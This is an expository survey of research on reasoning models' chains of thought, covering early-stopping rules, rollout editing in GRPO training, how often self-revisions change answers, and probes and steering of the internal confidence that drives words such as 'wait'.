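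The effect remained after Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on short solutions, following the method of Chen and colleagues. The model's AIME traces became shorter, but those in the half with the more distant guesses were still 35% longer than the rest, compared with 43% before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 63.3% to 50.0%, or from 19 problems to 15.

### What early stopping saves

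In practice, a stopping rule can't check answers against a key, so many rules stop the trace when the model's confidence in a forced answer is high enough or when several forced answers in a row agree. Min and colleagues applied both kinds of rule to complete traces to see where they would have stopped. The answer at the first stopping point was wrong 44% of the time when the rule required confidence above 0.95, and 64% of the time when it required three identical answers in a row.

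In 42% of the wrong stops based on confidence and 55% of those based on agreement, the full trace went on to reach the right answer. A model can evidently give the same wrong forced answer several times while it is still working towards the right one.

Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, also checks whether the reasoning still adds anything new. A small embedding model compares each step with the one before it. If the step seems repetitive, PUMA forces a trial answer, then another at the next repetitive step. It ends the reasoning if the two answers agree, confidence in the first is above 0.98 and confidence in the second is not noticeably lower. A fallback rule ends long traces that keep repeating themselves.

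Counting the trial answers, PUMA generated 26.2% fewer tokens on average and preserved accuracy. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. Min and colleagues link this rise to models that drift away from a right answer, but it came entirely from two AIME sets of 30 problems each. Accuracy on the three larger sets was unchanged or slightly lower. A cruder rule, which stopped when consecutive trial answers agreed, removed 82% of this model's tokens but reduced its accuracy to 35.1%.

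Shorter traces don't necessarily prevent harm either. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved the length of the traces and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, but the harm rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. On their definitions, accuracy plus the harm rate is the share of questions for which any forced answer was right, and it rose from 76.6% to 82.7%. Stopping early can't raise that share, because it only removes chances to be right. Something else must therefore have differed between the two conditions, which makes the small loss of accuracy safer to rely on than the rise in harm.

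### Text that was surplus only in hindsight

Even a stopping rule that preserves accuracy doesn't show that the removed text was useless, because the answer could have been wrong until it was checked. Suppose the first answer is right in 80 of 100 traces. The model then checks its work in all 100, corrects eight of the 20 wrong answers and leaves the other 92 answers unchanged. If everything after the first match with the final answer counts as surplus, all the checking in those 92 traces is surplus. But without any checking, the model would get 80 questions right instead of 88.

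To remove only the surplus, the model would have to predict which eight answers need correcting. Checking can therefore be a sensible policy even when most checks change nothing. Finding out how often real models revise a candidate answer, and whether revising helps, requires counting the revisions.

A correct forced answer also doesn't prove that the model had settled on it. Cutting the trace short and adding a prompt make the model answer when it would otherwise have continued, and it may give a best guess that it was about to test. Probes that predict the model's answer from its activations avoid this interruption, but they have other problems.

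### Why outcome-based training can leave the surplus alone

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct trace earns the same reward whether it ends at once or continues for another 3,000 tokens. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, show the consequence for GRPO with a simplified formula for the update from one trace:

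update ∝ A · ( Σ over sentences up to the answer + Σ over sentences after it )

A is the trace's advantage, and each sum adds up the directions in which changing the model would make those sentences more likely. Because the same A multiplies both sums, the text after the answer in a correct trace gets as much credit as the text that led to it.

This alone doesn't make traces longer, because the positive and negative updates would roughly cancel out if correct and incorrect rollouts contained equal amounts of surplus text. Wei, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format only, and found that correct rollouts repeated their answer more often than incorrect rollouts for the same question. As accuracy rose during training, words associated with checking became more frequent both before and after the point where a program could first extract the right answer.

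The increase before that point may well be useful, and a general penalty on length would discourage it too, so Wei, Shi and colleagues edit the rollouts instead. When a trace continues after the right answer has appeared, they search for the first place where the model can finish properly with that answer. They cut the trace there, have the model rewrite its closing response, and keep the edited version only if a checker confirms the answer. The edited trace joins the original in the same GRPO group, where edited traces score 1, correct originals score 0, and wrong traces score −1.

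Suppose a group contains two correct originals and an accepted edit of each. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the edits have an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. The negative advantage would also penalize the reasoning that each original shares with its edit, so the researchers exclude that shared opening from the original's update. Only the text after the cut becomes less likely. They report that this method shortened traces, mainly in the text after the answer had appeared, and preserved performance in mathematics, science questions and programming.

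Min and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO on rollouts that started from the stopping points PUMA had flagged, and added a bonus for short correct traces. Across three sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.0%, with 34.9% fewer tokens. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy to 65.8% but used 3.4% more tokens than the untrained model. Both versions ran without PUMA after training, so the model trained from PUMA's stopping points had learned to stop earlier without needing an answer key or an outside signal.

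## How often does a revision change the answer, and does it help?

Revisions are easiest to count when a trace contains candidate answers, which the model states before its final answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared successive candidate answers in the traces of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation. Each model generated 3,427 rollouts on five sets of mathematics problems. The sets ranged from MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems that the best models almost always solve, to the AIME.

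The language model GPT-OSS-120B read each trace and marked every line that stated an answer or left only a trivial last step, such as adding two given numbers. It did not have to solve the problem itself. Four people checked 426 marked lines from 100 rollouts and accepted about 94% of them. They saw only marked lines, so they could not find answers the model had missed.

### Five kinds of transition

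Kang, Deng and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection, and they sort reflections by what happens to the answer. The right answer in the trace about the hall is 2,400, so the five kinds could look like this:

| Transition | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 2,400, then 2,400 | Confirms |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 2,491, then 2,491 | Confirms |
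| Wrong to right | 2,491, then 2,400 | Corrects |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 2,491, then 2,582 | Changes without correcting |
| Right to wrong | 2,400, then 2,491 | Spoils |

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it.

These percentages make revision look rarer than it is. The marking instructions covered every statement of an answer, including repetitions. If a model writes that the total is 2,400 and repeats the number in the next line, the repetition counts as a confirming reflection even though the model reconsidered nothing. A model can also correct itself only when its first answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, got 89.1% of its first answers right, so it could correct itself in only about one trace in nine.

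Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers avoids both problems. The table shows four of the eight models, averaged over the five problem sets:

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
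| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Kang, Deng and colleagues report that, across all eight models, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The averages in their appendix imply a slightly lower range for the token share, about 15% to 41%. They conclude that the first answer largely determines the result.

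The gains look larger as a share of the errors in first answers. The later text removed between 7% and 19% of those errors, after subtracting the right answers that the models changed to wrong ones. The rate per reflection can still be low because a trace can contain several reflections. Qwen3-8B's traces averaged 5.4 candidate answers, so 100 traces contained about 440 reflections and produced a net gain of 3.5 right answers, which is less than one per 100 reflections.

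The benefit also varied between problem sets. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH-500, which removed two thirds of its errors, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on the 2024 AIME. Some of the gain on MATH-500 may be an artifact of the marking procedure. Many MATH-500 answers are expressions, whereas AIME answers are whole numbers. If the procedure treated an incomplete expression as the first answer, the complete one that followed would look like a correction.

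### When rare corrections are worth the cost

Whether so few corrections justify so much checking depends on the price of tokens and the cost of a mistake. If c is the cost of the extra text per question, g the net increase in the probability of a right answer, and V the value of being right instead of wrong, the extra text pays for itself when

g × V > c

Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 100 questions at a price of $1 per million tokens. With the averages above, the text after the first answers amounts to 330,500 tokens and costs 33 cents. It yields 3.5 additional right answers, at about 9 cents each. The checking is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost the user more than that, even though over 90% of the reflections changed nothing. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, which gained only 1.5 points, an additional right answer would cost about 21 cents at the same price. (The calculation ignores delays and other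 uses of the tokens, such as a fresh attempt at the problem.)

Kang, Deng and colleagues tried to save tokens by stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning early. They trained one small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and another to predict from the question alone whether a correction was likely. Qwen3-8B stopped at its third candidate answer if the second model predicted a correction, and at its first otherwise. Stopping early saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%, which means about a fifth more errors.

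Always stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. That loss is close to the 3.5 points that Qwen3-8B gained after its first answers. Comparing first and final answers therefore seems to give a fair estimate of what the later text contributes.

### Learning from traces with more reflection

The later text may also be useful as training data. Kang, Deng and colleagues cut copies of correct traces after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each trace then added a final answer to each shortened copy. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Traces cut at the sixth answer were longer, so their set covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 in the set cut at the first.

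The researchers then trained two ordinary language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate the traces. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest versions gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that difference, and later corrections for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from better first answers and 1.15 from corrections.

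Kang, Deng and colleagues suggest that several lines of reasoning about the same problem expose a model to more ways of solving it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and it used traces that repeated the right answer more than six times, which contain few examples of correcting a wrong answer.

A second experiment trained models on traces that included corrections. The researchers chose about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a correction and a trace that only confirmed a right answer, and varied the share of corrections from 0% to 100%. In the trained models, the probability that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend. At least on this scale, imitating corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

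The gains from reinforcement learning also came mostly from better first answers. Two MiroMind models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, gained 7.7 and 4.6 points from better first answers during this training, and 0.1 and 0.3 points from later corrections. Both had already learned to imitate reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't show where their tendency to revise came from.

### Changes of strategy in a million traces

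A model can also revise its method before it has stated an answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched over a million traces for such revisions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Every 50 training steps, each model wrote eight traces per test problem at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.

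A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a phrase such as "wait" followed by a substantial change of plan. GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed substantially, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Pairs of annotators averaged only 0.42, so people often disagree about what counts as a change of strategy.

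About 6.3% of all traces contained a shift. In the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for a stricter event. It occurs for a particular problem at training checkpoint k when three conditions hold:

1. At every earlier checkpoint i, P(correct) < δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint i, P(shift) < δ₂.
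3. At checkpoint k, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃.

The model must have failed on the problem before and rarely changed strategy on it, and the traces in which it changes strategy must now be more accurate than its traces overall. The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ set how strict these three conditions are. With δ₁ and δ₂ at 2/8 and any positive gain in accuracy accepted, the smallest model met all three conditions in 92 of 16,000 pairs of math problem and checkpoint (0.57%) at the highest temperature.

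The design makes these events hard to find. The smallest model shifted strategy in about 2.6% of its mathematics traces. If shifts were spread evenly, a set of eight traces would contain at least one only about 19% of the time, and a set without a shift can't meet the third condition. The definition also excludes every problem the model had often solved earlier. The rarity of these events is good evidence against sudden new abilities that depend on changing strategy, but we can infer little from it about whether an ordinary revision helps.

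d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that shifts did not become more frequent during training, and that traces with shifts did not become reliably more accurate than the others at any stage. However, training changed these models only modestly. Over about 1,000 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 31% to 35% on mathematics, and it still solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles.

### Does changing strategy cause mistakes?

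The difference between 2.6% and 16.4% is mostly due to which task the shifts came from. Rush Hour accounted for about 83% of the smallest model's shifts, and the model almost never solved those puzzles, whether or not it changed strategy. In mathematics, traces with a shift were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for those without. On crosswords, traces with a shift did better, at 20.1% compared with 9.6%.

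A model may also change strategy more often on harder problems. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem and adjusted for temperature, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 to 8.3 points. The apparent advantage on crosswords shrank from 10.5 to 3.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even the remaining 8.3 points may not be an effect of the shifts, because a model may change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose it changes strategy only when it reaches a contradiction, and that these attempts would succeed 5% of the time without the change and 15% with it. The shifts would triple the chance of success, but traces that contain them would still be much less accurate than the average trace. Testing whether the shifts themselves lower accuracy requires an intervention, such as having the model continue from the same point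 with and without the shift.

The length limit may also have made it harder for a model to change strategy and still finish. The mathematics prompt set a cap of 750 tokens, so a model that abandoned its method after 500 would have only 250 left to complete another. In experiments by Kang, Deng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-0528 took an average of 2,241 tokens to reach its first answer on MATH-500.

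This matters for the test that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran on the much larger DeepSeek-R1 with the same prompt format. The model changed strategy in about 5% of its MATH-500 traces, and 20.4% of those were correct, compared with 54.3% of the others. But the updated version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 98.4% on the same problems in *First Try Matters*, so the restrictive format may have prevented the original from working normally.

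d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a mechanism for self-correction. Their results support a narrower conclusion, which is that a change of strategy was not a reliable sign of success in short traces, mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Telling a model to reconsider

The same study also tested the effect of prompting a revision. After recording a normal response, the researchers queried the model again under the same settings, with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" and asked it to think step by step. On MATH-500, accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 response pairs, about 50,600 changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

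d'Aliberti and Ribeiro present this as a benefit of triggering reconsideration under high uncertainty, but the 8.41 points cover all the mathematics samples. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for each token is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is high when the model divides its probability among many possible tokens, and the researchers averaged it over the response. The benefit was larger for the 20% of responses with the highest entropy. Spontaneous shifts, by contrast, did not reliably help even in that group.

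The effect varied by model and task. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller sample, but fell by 4.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. On crosswords, the smallest model gained only 0.45 points.

The second response is both a revision and a new attempt under a different prompt. Luck alone wouldn't explain a net gain, because the researchers asked for a second response whether the first answer was right or wrong, and a new attempt under the original prompt should be no more accurate on average. But the new prompt both expressed doubt about the earlier answer and asked the model to think step by step, and either could have helped. Three other wordings gave similar results, but all three also cast doubt on the reasoning and asked for a careful review or a restart. A prompt that asked for more careful work without expressing doubt would be a better comparison.

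Gains from revision are much more misleading when models retry only their failures. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions with an obvious wrong answer and one correct answer, without copying known ones. The models then reflected on their failed questions and replaced them in separate calls. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but it would have risen to about 41% even if each replacement had only the original 23% chance of being valid.

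That estimate assumes every question was equally hard, which is unlikely. The errors provide stronger evidence. When a second attempt failed, it repeated the original kind of failure about 85% of the time, most obviously when a model had copied an existing question and then copied another. Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to chance. Their experiment shows why an improvement after reflection needs to be compared with an improvement after simply trying again, although it doesn't concern revisions inside a trace.

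### Finding a conflict without resolving it

In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined where a revision goes wrong. They gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles in Chinese and English. A rebus represents a word or phrase through pictures, the arrangement of characters and similar sounds. After each step of a trace, they recorded the candidate answers, the clues in use, and whether the clues supported or contradicted the candidates. Language models helped with the annotation.

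In one study, a revision counts as substantive only if something triggers it, it changes the candidates, clues or the relation between them, and it rests on evidence in the puzzle. By this standard, models averaged 0.53 substantive revisions per rebus puzzle, 0.32 per problem on the 2024 AIME and 0.03 per problem on MATH-500. In *First Try Matters*, by contrast, several models stated more candidate answers on MATH-500 than on the AIME. The two results are compatible if models repeat their answers more on easy problems and rethink them more on hard ones.

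In traces with both an initial and a final answer, all eleven models' final answers were more accurate than their initial ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, corrected 22.8% of its wrong initial answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, but its visible traces averaged only 105 characters, too little to show much about how it reached its answers.

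Depending on the model, models failed to adopt 7.7% to 60.2% of the better states they discovered. "Better" here combines the correctness of the answer, the coverage of the clues and the fit between the two. Among traces that explicitly identified a conflict, 32.7% to 66.9% contained no effective revision afterwards.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the earlier text was keeping the models from correcting wrong answers. They took 60 points from Qwen 3.7 Plus and 44 from Qwen 3.8 Max where the model had noticed a conflict while favoring a wrong answer. In one condition, the model continued with its earlier reasoning in view. In the other, they removed that reasoning but kept the picture, the task and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

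| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Both models gave up wrong answers far more often when the earlier text was removed, but they usually replaced them with other wrong ones. Right answers increased by only five cases for the first model and two for the second. Removing the text also led to more mistakes at comparison points where the model's answer had been right. Earlier reasoning evidently makes a model keep its answer, whether right or wrong.

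When the models wrote three independent continuations and chose among them, Qwen 3.7 Plus sometimes failed to select a right answer it had found. With its earlier reasoning removed, it found the right answer in 16 of 60 cases but selected it in only 10 of those. Qwen 3.8 Max found the right answer in nine of 44 cases and selected it every time, so its main difficulty at these points was finding the answer rather than recognizing it.

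Another test supports the same conclusion. When Guo and colleagues told three models what the pictures showed, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points. Adding a hint about how the puzzle worked changed accuracy by a further −2 to +5 points. A model that has misread a picture may correctly notice that its answer doesn't fit, yet lack the information to find a better one.

### Why backtracking can matter when answers rarely change

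The low rate of corrections and the resampling results of Bogdan and colleagues come from methods that count different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. In the resampling experiments, sentences expressing uncertainty, including backtracking, influenced the outcome more than calculations did.

The studies differ mainly in which part of the trace they examine. *First Try Matters* counts changes between candidate answers, so it leaves out every revision before the first candidate answer. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote 73% of its tokens before stating an answer. Suppose it starts to list the cases in a counting problem, but there are hundreds, so it switches to a symmetry argument that gives the right answer. If it then checks the answer once, the paper's method would count a correct first answer and a confirmation, but not the switch that made the solution possible.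 Better first answers after training could therefore come partly from better revisions before the first answer.

Unlike average benefit, counterfactual importance does not depend on whether a change helps or hurts, so a doubt that leads a model away from a correct method can score as high as one that corrects a mistake. Backtracking can therefore have high importance but a small average benefit.

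A count of transitions also describes only the trace that the model wrote. If a model expresses doubt about its answer of 2,400, repeats the calculation and gets 2,400 again, the transition is a confirmation. But other rollouts that continued from the same doubt might have reached a different answer, and resampling includes those alternatives.

Finally, Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model only sometimes solved, whereas Kang, Deng and colleagues included many that their models nearly always solved. Measuring the importance of backtracking separately before and after the first candidate answer, on the same problems, would show how much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of problems and how much from revisions that the counts leave out.

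## Does the model's internal state change when it writes "wait"?

Counting transitions shows what a revision did to the written answer, but not whether anything changed inside the model. If the answer was already fixed internally before "wait", the check that follows might have no chance of changing it. To look for an internal change, researchers train probes to predict the coming answer from the model's activations and track that prediction through the trace.

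### How an attention probe works

At every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations at one token by learned weights to get a score for each possible answer. This often fails in the middle of a trace, because a token picked at random may carry little information about the answer. An attention probe combines the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. In its simplest form, with hᵢ as the activations at token i, it computes

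aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

P(answer) = softmax( W · Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ )

The probe learns q, which determines how much weight aᵢ each token gets, and W, which turns the weighted average into scores. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS-120B. The probes used the start of a trace, cut off at a random point, to predict the model's final answer to a four-option multiple-choice question, whether that answer was right or wrong. On new questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a test that covers 57 subjects, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, close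 to chance.

The 88.0% shows that the activations contain information about the coming answer. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or has settled on an answer. The random labels are also a weak control. No probe could learn anything from them that would help with new questions, so they can't rule out that the attention probe works out part of the answer itself from what the activations encode about the question. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this problem by defining commitment without a probe, as the point where the model's probabilities for the possible answers become stable. The probe then tests only whether this state can be recovered from the activations.

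Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether a model uses the information. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the component of the activations associated with the answer. At the layer where this had the largest effect, it changed whether the answer was correct in 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and in 55% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a set of logic questions. Some of these changes may come from general disruption to the model.

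### Early answers to easy questions

Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with two other ways of predicting the answer from an unfinished trace. One was to force the model to answer at that point. The other was to have a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either judge which option the model was heading for or reply "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, whereas the monitor could predict the answer only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" had meant. The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods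 started near chance and improved gradually.

To quantify the difference, they measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the gap between the monitor's rate and that of the probe or the forced answers:

| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
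| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. Difficulty explains less for GPT-OSS, where the gap on harder questions is still more than half as large as on easier ones.

The measure compares how fast accuracy improves. If a probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 30% to 70%, the measured gap would be zero, even though the probe was 20 points ahead throughout. The monitor was also instructed not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" rather than guess early. Some of its delay on easy questions therefore reflects caution, and a trace that works through the options before choosing one would count as performative even if nothing was hidden.

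The probes were trained only on MMLU questions, which could explain some of their lower accuracy on GPQA. But forced answers, which need no training, gave nearly the same result for DeepSeek-R1, so its answers probably do emerge later.

### Model size and early exit

The answer was also easier to predict early in larger models. Averaged over all positions on MMLU-Redux, probe accuracy was 55.4% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for the full DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the answers from the start and need less reasoning to reach them. But the models also differ in training, since only the largest was itself trained by reinforcement learning. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also failed in most layers,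 possibly because their training was unstable.

A probe can serve as a stopping rule. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's trace as soon as the probe's confidence in one option reached a threshold, and took that option as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% and also kept 97%. (The paper's abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, without thresholds.)

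### Revisions in confident traces

If revisions were only a matter of style, they should be equally common whether or not the model is confident. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label three kinds of revision in each paragraph: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They called a trace highly confident if the probe gave its top answer at least 90% probability throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 traces met this standard.

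| Revisions per paragraph | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 |

A 100-paragraph trace would therefore contain about two revisions if the model was confident throughout, and four or five otherwise. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with rates of 0.053 and 0.096.

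This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that revisions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The overall rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.038 revisions per paragraph, which implies that the highly confident traces contained about 28% of the paragraphs and 15% of the revisions. The other 85% of revisions were in the remaining traces, a much broader group than traces with large shifts. That group would include, for example, a trace in which the probe stayed at 70% throughout.

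Question difficulty could also cause the difference. A hard question may make the model less confident and more likely to revise, even if no single revision coincides with an internal change.

### Does the shift come before or after the word?

In some traces, the text and the probe's prediction clearly change together. For a question about what a print statement without parentheses does in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favored the output that Python 2 would give, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to about 90%. Then the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another option.

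To see whether this was typical, Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probability of the top answer from one paragraph to the next, and for revisions within ten paragraphs of those shifts. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one, but shifts were hardly more likely than usual after a revision. This suggests that the internal change tends to come before the change in wording. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond.

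The main text reports the opposite order for GPT-OSS, with revisions preceding shifts on both sets of questions. Results in the appendix partly contradict this. On MMLU-Redux, 59% of the stretches after a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of those without a shift, so here too wording followed shifts. GPT-OSS also writes short traces, so ten paragraphs can cover much of the text. Because the results changed substantially with the window size and threshold, Boppana and colleagues conclude that no simple rule determines which comes first.

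"Wait" may also serve different purposes at different points in a trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of the word by whether they come before or after the jump in the answer's probability. Before the jump, it usually introduces another approach or an objection, while afterwards it mostly introduces a check or a restatement.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located this jump in mathematics, logic and science traces from three open models by forcing the model to answer after every sentence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest in the same trace. Some traces went through one or more confident but temporary answers before the boundary, and these traces were more than twice as long as the rest. After the boundary,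 the model still often expressed doubt or rechecked its work, but the forced answer almost always stayed the same.

The researchers chose traces likely to show a clear rise in confidence, leaving out those where the model could answer correctly without a trace and those where the full trace raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. The text after the boundary also had some effect on the answer. When the researchers altered half of the numbers in that part of AIME traces, the answer changed in 28% of runs, although the reasoning that had led to it was intact.

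### Can the model tell whether an answer is right?

It makes sense for a model to write "wait" when its current answer is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about whether its current answer is correct. They split traces from five distilled models and one trained by reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B, into passages that each ended in an intermediate answer. They then trained a small probe to predict, from the activations at the end of each passage, whether its answer was correct.

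They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic questions. For a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, it was above 0.9 on AIME, though the test covered only 25 problems. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems worked fairly well on others, but those trained on school mathematics reached only 0.56 on the logic questions.

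The probe could partly predict whether an answer was right before the model had written it. On MATH, its accuracy was 79% at the end of a passage and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. These accuracies are hard to interpret, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would nearly match the 79%. The AUC is more convincing, but it compares answers to different problems, so a probe could score well above 0.5 just by detecting which problems are easy. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would show whether the probe detects errors.

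Stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B once the probe's confidence reached 85% cut token use on MATH by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold cut token use by 19% and left accuracy at 88.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode correctness but don't use it efficiently. However, the probe learned from an answer key which patterns go with right answers, and the model may have no mechanism that combines the same information into a decision to stop.

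### Making "wait" more or less likely

A more direct test is to change a model's internal confidence and see whether it still writes "wait". Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* with three 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled model. They looked at points where a model had just stated an answer and could have stopped. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models stated it several times. If the model went on to state an answer again, a word like "wait", "but" or "hmm" came next at least half the time, compared with about 2% of the time or less after the last statement.

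At each point, the researchers appended a sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, which gave them a confidence direction v. In a separate run, they added a multiple of v to the activations h at the end of the stated answer:

h′ = h + αv

Adding the direction (α = 1) lowered the probability that the next word would signal backtracking by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting it (α = −1) raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. The direction came from confidence ratings, not examples of backtracking, so it does not simply represent the word "wait". A direction taken from the difference between final and earlier answers changed backtracking about as much but had little effect on the ratings. Replacing the stated answer with a more confidently worded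 one had only a modest effect.

The change also affected what the model wrote next. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding a small amount of the direction after an intermediate answer, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average and stated the answer about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy. When they subtracted it, the models wrote 2,511 more tokens and stated the answer almost five more times. Adding the direction from the start of the trace was riskier. Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because higher confidence suppressed useful early doubts.

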